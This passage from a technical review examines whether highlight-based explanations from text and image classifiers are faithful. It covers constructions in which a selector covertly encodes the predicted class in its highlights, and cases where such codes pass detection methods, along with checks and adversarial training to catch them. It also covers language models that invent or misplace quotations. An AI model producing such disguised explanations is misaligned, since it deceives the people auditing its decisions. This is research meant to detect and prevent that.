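Most of the benefit came from the teacher's choice of patches. On CIFAR-10, a ViT Small student reached 88.9% accuracy without a teacher, 96.7% when it imitated only the teacher's selections, and 70.2% when it imitated only the teacher's class probabilities. Imitating another select-predict classifier of its own size gave 91.1%. Steadier training thus accounts for about 2 points of the improvement, and the larger model's better selections account for most of the rest.

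Dropping joint training and learning only from the teacher lowered ViT Small's score from 96.8% to 96.7% and ViT Tiny's from 93.6% to 92.8%. Dai and Goebel point out that this version resembles FRESH, because both components learn separately from selections another model has already made. The small drops suggest that separate training loses little when the selections are good.

In one text example, a review praises a film but criticises its television adaptation. The student model, BERT Mini, misclassified the review because of the criticism, but classified it correctly after learning from the teacher's highlights.

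The method requires a good teacher, and retraining the same design doesn't always produce one. On CIFAR-100, the teacher was a single ViT Base run with 84.8% accuracy, while ten such runs averaged 83.0%. The ViT Small students averaged 84.5%, which is better than the average ViT Base run but worse than their own teacher.

### Which full-text model to compare with

On IMDB, the students scored higher than full-text models of the same size. BERT Small scored 90.6% with highlights and a teacher, compared with 88.9% with the full text, and BERT Mini scored 89.2%, compared with 87.7%. On the image tasks, every student scored lower than the full-input model of the same size.

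The IMDB result doesn't show that highlights improve accuracy, because only the select-predict classifiers had a larger model to learn from. A fair test would also train a full-text BERT Small with a full-text BERT Base as its teacher, but Dai and Goebel do not report this comparison. Distillation usually improves small models, so the select-predict classifiers' lead would probably shrink and could disappear.

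Someone choosing a classifier should compare it with the most accurate full-text model they could run instead. If their hardware can run full-text BERT Base, which scores 91.4%, the BERT Small student loses 0.8 points and the BERT Mini student loses 2.2, or about 200 and 550 more errors on the 25,000 test reviews. A select-predict classifier built on BERT Base would lose only 0.2 points, so they would have little reason to use a student.

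The students are more useful where computing power is limited, and Dai and Goebel suggest mobile devices for healthcare. But a select-predict BERT Small needs more computing power than a full-text BERT Small because it contains two BERT Small networks, a selector and a predictor, instead of one. A device that can run both networks may be able to run a larger full-text model, which would then be the right comparison.

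## Checking that the accuracy kept comes from the highlighted words

A select-predict classifier can match a full-text model's accuracy and still produce highlights that are worthless as explanations, because the selector can classify the text itself and encode the class in the words it picks.

### The first-word construction

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe how to build such a classifier for positive and negative texts:

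1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts.
2. Use a selector that runs this classifier and then passes on the first word of the text if the output is "positive", or the first two words if it is "negative".
3. Train a predictor to reproduce the full-text classifier's output from the selected words.

The predictor only has to count the words it receives, outputting "positive" for one and "negative" for two, so it is exactly as accurate as the full-text classifier. With the BERT model that Jain and colleagues trained on SST, this construction would score 0.90 using one or two words per sentence, whereas FRESH scored 0.81 using three or four.

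The highlight is faithful in the accepted sense, because the predictor received no other text. It is also short and unbroken, which keeps its penalty low. With λ₂ set to twice λ₁, Lei and colleagues' cost function gives a penalty of at most 5λ₁ for one word and 6λ₁ for two adjacent words, compared with 10λ₁ for the phrase about the colour of the beer. The training objective therefore favours the code over the real evidence.

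Joint training could find a similar code without anyone intending it. Jethani and colleagues prove that a selector can encode the class by selecting a single word if the text fully determines the class. In a sixty-word review, for instance, the position of the selected word could distinguish up to sixty classes. If the penalty rises with every selected word, the one-word code is the best solution.

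This is a problem for anyone who judges highlights by accuracy alone. Dai and Goebel recommend accuracy at a given highlight length as the more objective measure, because comparing highlights with human markings penalises a model when its highlights correctly reveal a bias in its data. But the first-word construction would get the best possible score on their measure.

Zheng and colleagues also describe a version that is harder to spot. The selector again runs the full-text classifier first, then picks the three most positive or most negative words, depending on the prediction. These highlights would look reasonable to a reader, although the selector picks them to match a prediction the classifier has already made. A developer could also train a single neural network to imitate this selector, which would hide the two steps.

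### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

Jacovi and Goldberg call a highlight a Trojan explanation if it carries information in a way that its reader would not expect. They list three types:

- **The pattern of selection encodes the class.** The selector might highlight the beginning of the text for one class and the end for another. The first-word construction is of this type.
- **Arbitrary tokens stand for classes.** A comma might mean one class and a full stop another, or the number of capital letters might decide.
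- **One class is the default.** The selector passes on evidence for every other class, and the predictor outputs the default class when it finds none. The highlight for that class can then consist of any irrelevant words.

A dominant selector also determines the class itself, but passes on words that look like ordinary evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a review whose writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. In their example, "Iran" predicts a negative review better than "disappointed" does, because people often write that they were not disappointed. The selector therefore classifies the review as negative because of "Iran". But it has learned to imitate human highlights, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason for a negative verdict, so it passes on "disappointed" instead. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the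 prediction positive, but a reader would think the model had misunderstood "disappointed".

The predictor can rely on "disappointed" because the selector passes it on only after classifying the review as negative. In the earlier example of a hundred reviews, 80 of them negative, the predictor made 20 errors because it received "disappointed" from every review. If the selector passes the word on only from the negative reviews and picks another word from the rest, the predictor can classify all hundred correctly, even though "disappointed" gives the reader no better evidence than before.

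Changing words outside the highlights can reveal a dominant selector, because those words can affect the prediction only by changing what the selector highlights. Reading the highlights alone will not reveal one.

To measure how easily the highlight changes, Zheng and colleagues trained HardKuma and Lei and colleagues' design on SST-5, then replaced single words in the test sentences with near-synonyms. In a sample of 100 replacements, people judged that 91 preserved the sentiment and that the same highlight would still support the prediction in all 91. Even when the prediction stayed the same, the highlight changed in about 34% of cases with HardKuma and 23% with Lei and colleagues' design. With HardKuma, more than 70% of these changes affected words other than the replaced one.

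They also showed graduate students with machine-learning knowledge ten examples of the model's selections, then asked them to match highlights to the original and altered sentences. The students got 45 of 80 pairs right, compared with about 40 expected from guessing. These results suggest that people would have trouble noticing a covert signal in the highlights, though an unstable selector isn't necessarily sending one.

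### Predicting the decision without reading the highlight

To test for the first type of Trojan explanation, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate neural network to predict each classifier's decision from the row of zeros and ones alone. The table shows its scores in percent, with dashes where training did not converge or there is no result.

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | HardKuma | FRESH |
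|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AG News | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20News | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Elec | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |

The first-word construction would score 100. The design of Lei and colleagues exceeded chance by the most, 19 points on IMDB, which is 38% of the distance from chance to a perfect score. The patterns therefore contain some information about the decision, but a predictor using only what this network found could not reach the accuracies these designs usually achieve.

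FRESH scores lowest on SST-2, AG News and IMDB. This is consistent with its training, because the selector and predictor are trained separately, so the selector can't learn a code from the predictor's feedback. The 52.2 on SST-2 is close enough to 50 that a slight bias in the classifier toward one class could explain it.

For the second type, Jacovi and Goldberg took ten counts from each highlight, of several punctuation marks and symbols, capital letters, and selected tokens. They trained one classifier to predict the decision from these counts and, as a baseline, another to predict it from the same counts in the full text.

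| Source of the counts | AG News | IMDB | 20News | Elec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 41.4 | 51.2 | 8.9 | 56.4 |
| Lei and colleagues | 46.8 | 57.8 | – | 60.4 |
| HardKuma | 47.7 | – | 9.7 | – |
| FRESH | 43.3 | 52.5 | 12.5 | 57.7 |

All nine highlight scores are above the baseline, by 0.8 to 6.6 points. If the selection had nothing to do with the class, a highlight's counts should be less informative than the full text's, since a highlight contains only part of the punctuation. But a sensible selector could also cause the increase. On AG News, for example, it might select names for some topics and ordinary nouns for others, which would change the number of capital letters.

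The results in the first table are also less alarming when compared with this baseline. Simple counts from the full text predicted 41.4% of the AG News decisions, about as many as the selection patterns did. Each pattern has one digit per word, so it also shows the length of the text, which alone may help to predict the topic. Chance is therefore too low a baseline for the pattern test.

Jacovi and Goldberg concede that their results don't prove the predictors used these signals, only that nothing rules it out. Human highlights can also reveal the class, as they do in E-SNLI.

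*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a paper on auditing benchmarks with evidence from drone intent recognition, states the distinction formally. A property M is decodable if some method can recover it from a model's internal representation. But the model f may still ignore M, in which case

P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) = P(f(O) | do(M = m₂))

for all values m₁ and m₂. Here O is the input, and "do" means that an experimenter sets M to a value instead of just observing it. In a select-predict classifier, M could be the selection pattern. Finding out whether the predictor uses it requires changing the pattern while keeping the words, or changing the words while keeping the pattern.

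### A check for every accuracy comparison

A developer can combine these ideas into a check on held-out texts, with the trained classifier left unchanged:

1. Predict the classifier's decisions from the selection pattern alone. Compare the result with always guessing the most common decision and with a prediction from text length alone.
2. Predict the decisions from punctuation, capital letters and highlight length, and compare the result with the same counts from the full text.
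3. Replace every selected word with the same neutral token, keep the pattern, and run the predictor again. Count how often it repeats its original decision.
4. Keep the selected words in order but move them to different positions, and count how many decisions change.
5. Replace words outside the highlight that should not affect the class, such as the names of countries, and count how many predictions change.
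6. Give the highlights to a model that learned from full texts, and measure its accuracy.

Steps 1 and 2 look for signals, and steps 3 and 4 test whether the predictor uses the pattern. Step 3 gives clearer evidence than step 4. A predictor can change its decisions in step 4 because the input is unfamiliar, but unfamiliar input can't easily explain why it would repeat its decisions in step 3, after losing all the words. In the first-word construction, the predictor would repeat every decision. If a two-class classifier loses only one point of accuracy but repeats 95% of its decisions on neutral tokens, the accuracy comes mostly from the pattern.

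The fifth step checks for dominant selectors. The sixth can reveal meaningless highlights, because a full-text model given only the first word or two of a text should do little better than guessing. But a low score does not prove that the highlights are a code for the label, because the shortened texts are also unfamiliar to this model.

A high score in the last step doesn't prove that a highlight is honest either. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tested EVAL-X, a detection method that gives highlights to a separate evaluator model. The study took a model's predicted labels and deliberately encoded them in highlights. Highlights made of words statistically associated with the predicted label passed both EVAL-X measures at every length from 10 to 100 tokens. These words were unrelated to how the model reached its prediction, much like those in Zheng and colleagues'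 disguised construction.

### Training against an adversary

Some methods try to prevent covert signals during training. One earlier approach gives the words the selector left out to a second classifier, and trains the selector to leave as little evidence in those words as possible. But Zheng and colleagues point out that the selector could pass on all the real evidence together with the first-word code, and the predictor could then use only the code. The real evidence would also make the highlight look more convincing.

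*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that joint training can create such signals, like the hyphen in the earlier beer review, even when the dataset contains no misleading correlations. In one of the paper's examples, the selector highlights only a full stop in a positive review.

A predictor trained on a random tenth of each beer review reached about 95% accuracy for smell on the training reviews, close to a full-text model. The full-text model got only about 58% right when given the same highlights, so they contained little real evidence. The predictor did much worse on validation reviews, so ordinary testing would expose this failure. The problem is harder to detect with a jointly trained selector, because the selector also reads the test reviews and can repeat its signal there.

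Their remedy, A2I, adds an attacker, a second selector that looks for words in the same text that make the predictor output the wrong class. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can easily find one in a negative review. Genuine praise is harder to find there. For two classes, the attacker and the predictor minimise

attacker loss = H(1 − Y, f(Z_A))

predictor loss = H(Y, f(Z)) + H([0.5, 0.5], f(Z_A))

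H is cross-entropy, which is low when the predictor's output f is close to the target. Y is the correct class, Z is the ordinary highlight and Z_A is the attacker's selection. The second term trains the predictor to treat the attacker's words as uninformative.

Many negative reviews do contain some praise, so this training also makes the predictor less confident about real evidence. If praise occurs in a share P₁ of positive reviews and P₂ of negative ones, and the attacker always finds it, Liu and colleagues calculate that the predictor settles on a probability of

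1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

for "positive" when it receives praise. With P₁ at 0.9 and P₂ at 0.3, this is 0.875. It is never below 0.75 as long as praise is at least as common in positive reviews, so the predicted class remains correct.

The theory behind A2I guarantees that a suitable attacker exists if the predictor relies on a pattern unrelated to the class and the attacker can select any words, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find this attacker. In the experiments on beer reviews, the attacker succeeded very often against ordinary joint training but only about half the time against A2I, which is close to what random outputs would give.

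The table shows accuracy in percent with highlights of about 10%. The first three columns cover beer reviews and the last three cover hotel reviews.

| Method | Look | Smell | Palate | Location | Service | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 79.7 | 82.9 | 84.7 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 96.0 |
| Joint training with A2I | 82.8 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 96.5 |
| FR | 82.2 | 86.7 | 84.5 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 96.0 |
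| FR with A2I | 84.6 | 86.9 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 97.0 | 95.5 |

A2I reduced accuracy little or not at all. Across all the highlight lengths tested, the largest drop was 1.2 points and the largest gain was 5.5. However, every text result comes from a single seed, and the study doesn't report full-text accuracy on the held-out reviews alongside these results. The beer reviews available for evaluation were also mostly positive, so always answering "positive" would be right about 75% of the time on the development set and more often on the reviews with human markings.

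### A lower bound on the information in a highlight

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) also uses an adversary, but derives a bound from the adversary's measured success. The predictor (Arthur) receives words from either the selector (Merlin) or the adversary (Morgana), without being told which, and can output "don't know" when the highlight is ambiguous.

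The bound concerns precision, which measures how well a highlight indicates the class on its own. Each text gets a score, which is the share of all texts containing its highlighted feature that belong to its class. Precision is the average of these scores. If half of all reviews that begin with "The" are positive, "The" has a precision of 0.5, even if a selector uses it as a perfect code. In the hundred reviews, "disappointed" has a precision of 0.8 for a negative review.

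Let ε_c be the largest error rate in either class when Merlin selects, with "don't know" counted as an error. Let ε_s be the largest rate at which Morgana gets Arthur to output the wrong class. Then

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one. The factor α compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on texts that contain the features Merlin uses, and κ describes how unevenly those features cluster in the two classes. If the classes are the same size, both error rates are 0.05, and α and κ are both 1, precision is at least 0.90.

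A large κ weakens the guarantee. Suppose six words of praise each appear in a different positive review, but all six appear together in one negative review. Each word has a precision of only 0.5, yet Merlin can use them to signal "positive" for six reviews, while Morgana can misuse them in only one. Here κ is 6, which lowers the bound in the previous calculation from 0.90 to 0.71. A κ of 20 would lower it to 0.44, too low to rule out a worthless highlight.

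Wäldchen and colleagues can't currently confirm that a real dataset has a small κ, so their bound depends on assuming that it does. The bound also requires Morgana to be roughly as capable as Merlin and applies only to tasks with two classes. They tested it on pairs of handwritten digits, where they could measure precision directly. The bound was always below the measured precision, as it should be, but it became much looser, and so guaranteed less, when Merlin could highlight only a few pixels.

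In another experiment, they trained a classifier on census data to accept only men, with one feature as the highlight, and penalised Merlin for selecting "sex". Without an adversary, Merlin selected education for men and working hours for women, so the choice of feature still revealed the person's sex. With an adversary and the same penalty, Merlin selected "sex" again. With a larger penalty, Merlin stopped selecting it, but accuracy fell to 0.45, close to guessing. This drop was useful because the classifier could no longer discriminate by sex without the highlight showing it.

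Wäldchen and colleagues say that standard classifiers may be easier to train or more accurate, but they don't measure a general accuracy loss. They suggest that an auditor could test a commercial classifier with the auditor's own Morgana, provided it has as much computational power as the company's Merlin. The census experiment shows a limit of such an audit. They had removed marital status and relationship from the data because both correlate strongly with sex, and Merlin could otherwise have used them as legitimate, informative features.

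Dai and Goebel acknowledge, citing this work and A2I, that select-predict classifiers can still learn covert signals. They expect their method to restrict such signals in the student model because it has to imitate a teacher's highlights. They don't test this directly, and a student could learn any covert signals its teacher uses. Their small accuracy loss on IMDB therefore doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from the meaning of the highlighted words.

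## Predicting from the full text and highlighting afterwards

A classifier can avoid the accuracy loss by making its decision on the full text and then looking for a highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg call this order predict-select-verify. They propose it partly because a selector that runs after the decision can't influence that decision through covert signals.

### One review, step by step

1. The predictor reads the full text x and outputs a class, ŷ = m_p(x).
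2. The selector picks a highlight h.
3. The same predictor reads only the highlighted words. The highlight passes if m_p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ. Otherwise the selector has to find another one.

The user receives the class from step 1 regardless of the other two steps. The classifier therefore makes the same errors as the full-text model it contains, so it loses no accuracy.

Take the film review from Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a dominant selector: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that a predictor gives these outputs:

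| Words the predictor receives | Output |
|---|---|
| The whole review | negative |
| "Interesting movie" | positive |
| "disappointed that it's so short" | negative |
| "Interesting movie" and "disappointed" | positive |
| "Interesting movie" and "Iran" | negative |

The decision is "negative". If the selector tries "Interesting movie", the check fails. If it tries "disappointed that it's so short", the check succeeds, and the user sees those words and knows they are enough to make this predictor output "negative".

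Passing the check can mean very little. If a two-class predictor outputs "negative" for a blank text, neutral words will probably pass for every negative review. A random third of a long review often passes too. A developer can test how demanding the check is by running it on a blank text and on random highlights of the same length. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a highlight that passes can still be too trivial to help, such as the single word "nice" from a long product review with mixed opinions.

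### Why this class and not that one

Many highlights of the same text can pass, so the selector needs a way to choose a useful one. Jacovi and Goldberg draw on research on how people explain things to each other. Someone who asks "why P?" usually means "why P rather than Q?", and the answer depends on Q. Thirst explains why a person drank water rather than nothing, but not why they drank it rather than tea.

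In their contrastive procedure, the user names the class ĉ that they expected instead of the predicted class c, and marks a passage h that they think supports it. The predictor then reads h alone. If it doesn't output ĉ, the user learns that the predictor doesn't treat the passage as evidence for that class. If it does output ĉ, a search looks for the fewest additional words h_Δ that bring back the original decision:

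h_c = argmin |h + h_Δ|, subject to |h_Δ| > 0 and m_p((h + h_Δ) ⊙ x) = c

(The numbered steps in the paper reverse the condition for starting this search, but the definition and the worked examples follow the order given here.)

In the film review, a user who expected "positive" might mark "Interesting movie". The predictor also classifies these two words as positive. The search then adds each of the other eleven words in turn. "Disappointed" leaves the output positive, while "Iran" makes it negative. This shows the user that the country's name outweighed the praise, which the ordinary highlight did not reveal.

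The search tries every combination, so the amount of computation grows quickly. With 300 unmarked words, there are 300 single additions, 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million sets of three.

Jacovi and Goldberg also automate the user's part by starting from the longest highlight for which the predictor outputs the other class. In one AG News item, Siemens warns that a software flaw in its phones may hurt its profits. The correct class was business, but the model chose science and technology. The search showed that the model would have been right without the headline, and that any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" was enough to change the output. A developer could then check, for example, how the training data uses company names. The only evidence for the method is examples like this one, all of them model errors, with no test of whether it helps users understand or correct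 more decisions.

### What the highlight leaves out

A highlight that passes the check supports the decision but may omit some of what led to it, a limit Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. In the film review, "disappointed that it's so short" passes even if the predictor would have classified the full review as positive with the word "Iran" removed. Similarly, the classifier that predicts cancer from the hospital's name could highlight a description of a lesion, as long as the description passes the check.

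When the model predicts before highlighting, the selector can no longer cause the decision, but it can still show the reader an acceptable reason instead of the one that mattered. The risk is greatest if the selector has learned to imitate human highlights. This risk weakens Jacovi and Goldberg's claim that predicting first makes dominant selectors impossible.

Deleting the highlight and running the predictor on the remaining words gives some protection. If the predicted class stays the same, the remaining words were also enough to produce it, and the user should know that.

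### Predictors that have only seen whole texts

The check relies on the predictor's output for a fragment, but the predictor was trained only on whole texts. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, by Hase, Xie and Bansal, illustrates the problem with a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain the model's output for a word, a program replaces the word with BERT's mask token and compares the two outputs. The mask token never occurred in the sentiment training, so the output for it depends largely on the random starting weights and other settings. The explanation therefore partly reflects those weights and settings rather than what the model learned from the data.

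Jacovi and Goldberg's predictor is partly prepared for fragments, because BERT is pretrained to fill in masked words. However, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that such models are usually pretrained with only 12% or 15% of the words masked. A highlight that keeps 20% of the words hides the other 80%. They also warn that a model may lose its ability to handle the mask token when it is trained for a specific task.

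The more convincing reply is to train the predictor on fragments as well as whole texts. Jacovi and Goldberg include randomly highlighted texts in training. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each training text that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, with the same label. This improved accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Predict-select-verify therefore still loses no accuracy relative to the predictor it uses, but it could lose a little under a point relative to a conventionally trained model.

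Training on fragments also makes highlights less likely to pass the check by accident. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues searched for the words that kept a model's confidence in its original prediction highest. With a conventionally trained BERT, confidence was 1.7 points higher on the best highlights than on the full text. After training on fragments, it was 14.2 points lower. Some of the apparent support for the conventional model's predictions probably came from erratic outputs on unfamiliar input. The change was much smaller on most of the other datasets.

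Madsen and colleagues mask a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of each training batch and leave the other half intact to preserve performance on full texts. They also test whether the network's internal values for a highlighted text look like those for randomly masked validation texts. A clear mismatch is a reason to distrust the check, but finding none can't prove that the fragment is familiar.

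The way the program removes words also affects accuracy. In Hase and colleagues' tests, replacing random words with zeros, as in the formula, lowered a conventional BERT's accuracy on SST-2 by up to 10.5 points more than replacing them with the mask token. Training on fragments removed most of these differences. The program can also remove whole sentences. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) compares removing words with removing sentences and finds that the latter mostly avoids the shift away from normal text, except with RoBERTa.

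*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a softer method, which blanks out part of each word's vector depending on the word's importance. This makes the input less unusual, but the method is unsuitable for verifying a highlight because the predictor would still receive parts of the unselected words.

### Finding highlights by optimising a mask

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, search for a highlight in an ordinary trained classifier. Their method, MaRC, gives every word a value λ between 0 and 1 and mixes the text x with an uninformative text b, made of the padding tokens that BERT learns to ignore:

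x_keep = λ · x + (1 − λ) · b

x_drop = (1 − λ) · x + λ · b

The method then adjusts λ for this one text, without changing the classifier, to minimise

−L(x_keep, c) + L(x_drop, c) + Ω_λ + Ω_σ

L is the classifier's score for class c, such as the logarithm of its probability. The first term favours words that support the class, and the second penalises leaving such words out. Ω_λ keeps the highlight small, while Ω_σ favours connected passages. To connect neighbouring words, each word i has a weight wᵢ that also affects the words around it:

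λ_j = sigmoid(Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(−(i − j)² / σᵢ))

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A word two places away receives 2% of the weight when σᵢ is 1 and 37% when σᵢ is 4, so larger values of σᵢ produce longer passages.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested the method on Movies with a standard BERT model. The table compares the method with three others that score words individually or in small groups. The last two columns show the average drop in the probability of the correct class, in percentage points, across highlights covering 5% to 95% of the words.

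| Method | Match with human markings (F1) | Fall with only the highlight | Fall without the highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 2.8 | 51.8 |
| Occlusion | 0.432 | 2.2 | 41.5 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 4.7 | 49.6 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.428 | −1.5 | 72.8 |

Occlusion hides words and records the change in output. Shapley value sampling adds words in random order and records how much each one changes the output. Shapley value sampling found the words that affected the classifier most, while MaRC's highlights came closest to the words people marked. Shapley values may be better for a user who wants to know what influenced the decision, even if the result is harder to read.

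Without the penalty on the dropped words, deleting the highlighted text lowered the probability by only 30.4 points, so more of the evidence remained outside the highlight.

MaRC doesn't guarantee that every highlight passes the check. The optimised mask contains fractions, so the classifier receives many words partly masked, and the mask must be converted into a definite selection before the classifier can verify it. The search takes two to three minutes per text with BERT Base, or roughly 33 to 50 hours for a thousand texts, which is too slow when users expect an immediate answer.

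### A medical case with images

Digital pathology slides of tissue are so large that classifiers process them as hundreds or thousands of small tiles. In *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) freeze a trained slide classifier and add a small selector, FOCI, that ranks the tiles. Training rewards the selector if the classifier predicts the correct class from the selected tiles but not from the rest.

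The classifier still makes its prediction from the full slide. Jung and colleagues confirmed that its AUC stayed the same to four decimal places in every configuration they tried. (AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one.) They also measured AUC when the classifier received only a few tiles, which shows what a select-predict design might have lost with this classifier and selector:

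| Task | Full slide | About 30 selected tiles | 32 random tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer type | 0.974 | 0.963 | 0.969 |
| Breast cancer type | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.881 |
| Prostate cancer or benign | 0.989 | 0.934 | 0.931 |

The full slide here means up to 1,024 tiles. Predicting from about 30 of them would have left AUC unchanged on the breast slides and lowered it by 5.5 points on the prostate slides. On the lung slides, random tiles did slightly better than selected ones, so reproducing a prediction is weak evidence that the selected tiles are the important ones.

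Jung and colleagues also counted how many top-ranked tiles the classifier needed to reach 90% confidence in the correct class. With TransMIL, the classifier used in the table, FOCI reduced this number by 32% to 56% compared with a ranking derived from the classifier itself, including a drop from 7.3 tiles to 3.2 on the lung slides. These averages exclude slides that did not reach 90% confidence within 256 tiles, which were about 10% of the lung slides and 14% of the breast slides. Such a system needs a way to tell the user when it has found no compact highlight.

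FOCI shortened the highlights on all three tasks for only two of the seven classifiers tested. For the other five, it often made the highlights longer, in some cases because one or two tiles were already enough with the classifier's own ranking.

The researchers froze the classifier because, in a pilot run, training it together with the selector lowered validation AUC by more than 15 points within two passes through the data. They don't claim that the selected tiles are clinically sufficient. Pathologists gave only informal feedback on two slides, which suggested that isolated tiles don't fit how they review slides.

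### Language models that quote their evidence

A large language model can answer a question about a document and quote the supporting passage in the same response. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, tested this with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 300 texts from each of five datasets. The datasets were MultiRC, WikiAttack, Evidence Inference, SciFact (scientific claims checked against abstracts) and HealthFC (health claims checked against reviews and trial documents). Each prompt included a few solved examples. The table shows percent accuracy when the models answered without quoting, quoted before answering, and quoted after answering.

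| Dataset | GPT-4, no quote | Quote first | Quote after | Gemini, no quote | Quote first | Quote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 89.3 | 86.1 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| SciFact | 84.3 | 83.3 | 87.0 | 82.0 | 84.1 | 83.7 |
| WikiAttack | 77.7 | 74.3 | 79.0 | 70.3 | 69.0 | 72.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 80.9 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 76.7 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
| HealthFC | 73.3 | 78.3 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 81.9 | 80.9 |

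On the first three datasets, quoting first changed accuracy by between −3.4 and +2.1 points. With 300 texts, the unpaired 95% margin of error for these differences is about 5 to 7 points, so there was no clear effect.

Elbakian and Carton report a substantial gain on the two medical datasets, but part of it may come from how they computed the scores. When asked to quote first, GPT-4 returned no valid quotation for 40% of the Evidence Inference texts. The paper's counts of right and wrong answers add up to only 179 of the 300 texts, and 159 correct out of 179 gives the reported 88.8%, so the score leaves out the 121 failures. If these were mostly long or difficult articles, accuracy would have risen without any benefit from quoting. Counting the failures as errors would lower the score to 53%. Gemini failed on only one HealthFC text, and its gain there, 3.2 points, is within the margin of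 error.

A quoted passage may not be the only text the model used, because the model takes the whole document as input and generates the quotation as part of its output. Elbakian and Carton call such explanations "intrinsically unfaithful" for this reason. Their results show that an answer may depend little on one passage. When they deleted the human-marked evidence in Evidence Inference, GPT-4 still got 72.1% of the answers right, compared with 80.9% with the evidence present.

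They argue that quotations can still help people catch errors if wrong answers tend to come with wrong quotations. On Evidence Inference, GPT-4's quotations matched the human markings with an F1 score of 0.62 when its answer was right and 0.38 when it was wrong. On HealthFC, the scores were 0.37 and 0.29, too close for a poor match to be a reliable sign of a wrong answer.

A developer who wants the stronger guarantee can send only the quotations to the model in a second, separate request. The result is a select-predict classifier, with its usual risk of losing accuracy. Elbakian and Carton ran a similar test in which they gave GPT-4 only the passages that people had marked. Accuracy was 92.0% on Evidence Inference, 11 points higher than with the whole document, but 82.7% on MultiRC, nearly 7 points lower. Accuracy would probably be lower with passages chosen by a model.

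GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now old models, but studies from 2026 show that accurate quotation is still difficult. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), the models reliably cited the right documents but were much worse at locating the exact passage. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé (2026) found that existing methods that mix quotation with free text often produce invented quotations. In technical fields such as aircraft maintenance, fewer than 40% of their quotations were exact. Signé's method allows the model to quote only unbroken passages from the source documents. This guarantees that the quotation is genuine, but the answer may still be based on something other than the quoted passage.

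### The designs compared

The losses in the table are relative to a conventional full-text model, or to the same language model without quoting.

| Design | Accuracy loss | What the highlight guarantees | Dispute a user can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select-predict | Typically 1 to 9 points in the best older results; 0.2 on IMDB | The predictor received no other words | Whether the predictor saw a particular passage |
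| Heatmap | None | Nothing; the scores are estimates | None with certainty |
| Predict-select-verify | None, or about 0.7 points with training on fragments | The predictor gives the same class from these words alone | Whether the highlighted words are enough for the decision |
| Contrastive highlight | Same as predict-select-verify | Adding these words to the user's passage restores the decision | Whether the predictor treats the user's passage as evidence for another class, and what can outweigh it |
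| Mask optimisation | None | Nothing until the predictor has verified the final selection | Same as predict-select-verify, once verified |
| Tiles from a frozen classifier | None on the full slide | The classifier reaches a stated confidence from these tiles, if it does so at all | Whether the tiles are enough for the classifier's output |
| Quotation by a language model | No clear change on three datasets; uncertain on two medical ones | At most, that the passage is in the document | Whether the document contains the quoted words |

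None of these highlights can show that a particular word had no influence on the decision. In a select-predict classifier, the word may have influenced the selector, and in the other designs the model read it before deciding. A user can test for influence by changing the word in the full text and rerunning the complete classifier. If replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" turns a negative prediction positive, the country's name mattered, whether or not it was highlighted. If the prediction stays the same, the word may still have contributed, because the other words in the review could have been enough to produce that prediction.

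## What patients, the public and clinicians say about accuracy and explanation

Whether an accuracy loss is acceptable depends partly on what the people affected want. When people have to choose between an accurate medical AI system and an explainable one, most choose the accurate one. But in two surveys that inferred preferences from many smaller choices, explanation mattered more to patients and the public.

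### Two citizens' juries

In a citizens' jury, members of the public hear evidence from experts, discuss it for several days and then vote on a policy question. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 jurors, whom the organisers chose to resemble the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. Over five days, the jurors considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes them less accurate. They compared three systems:

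- **System A**, an expert system, is less accurate than human experts, but people can trace its reasoning from start to finish.
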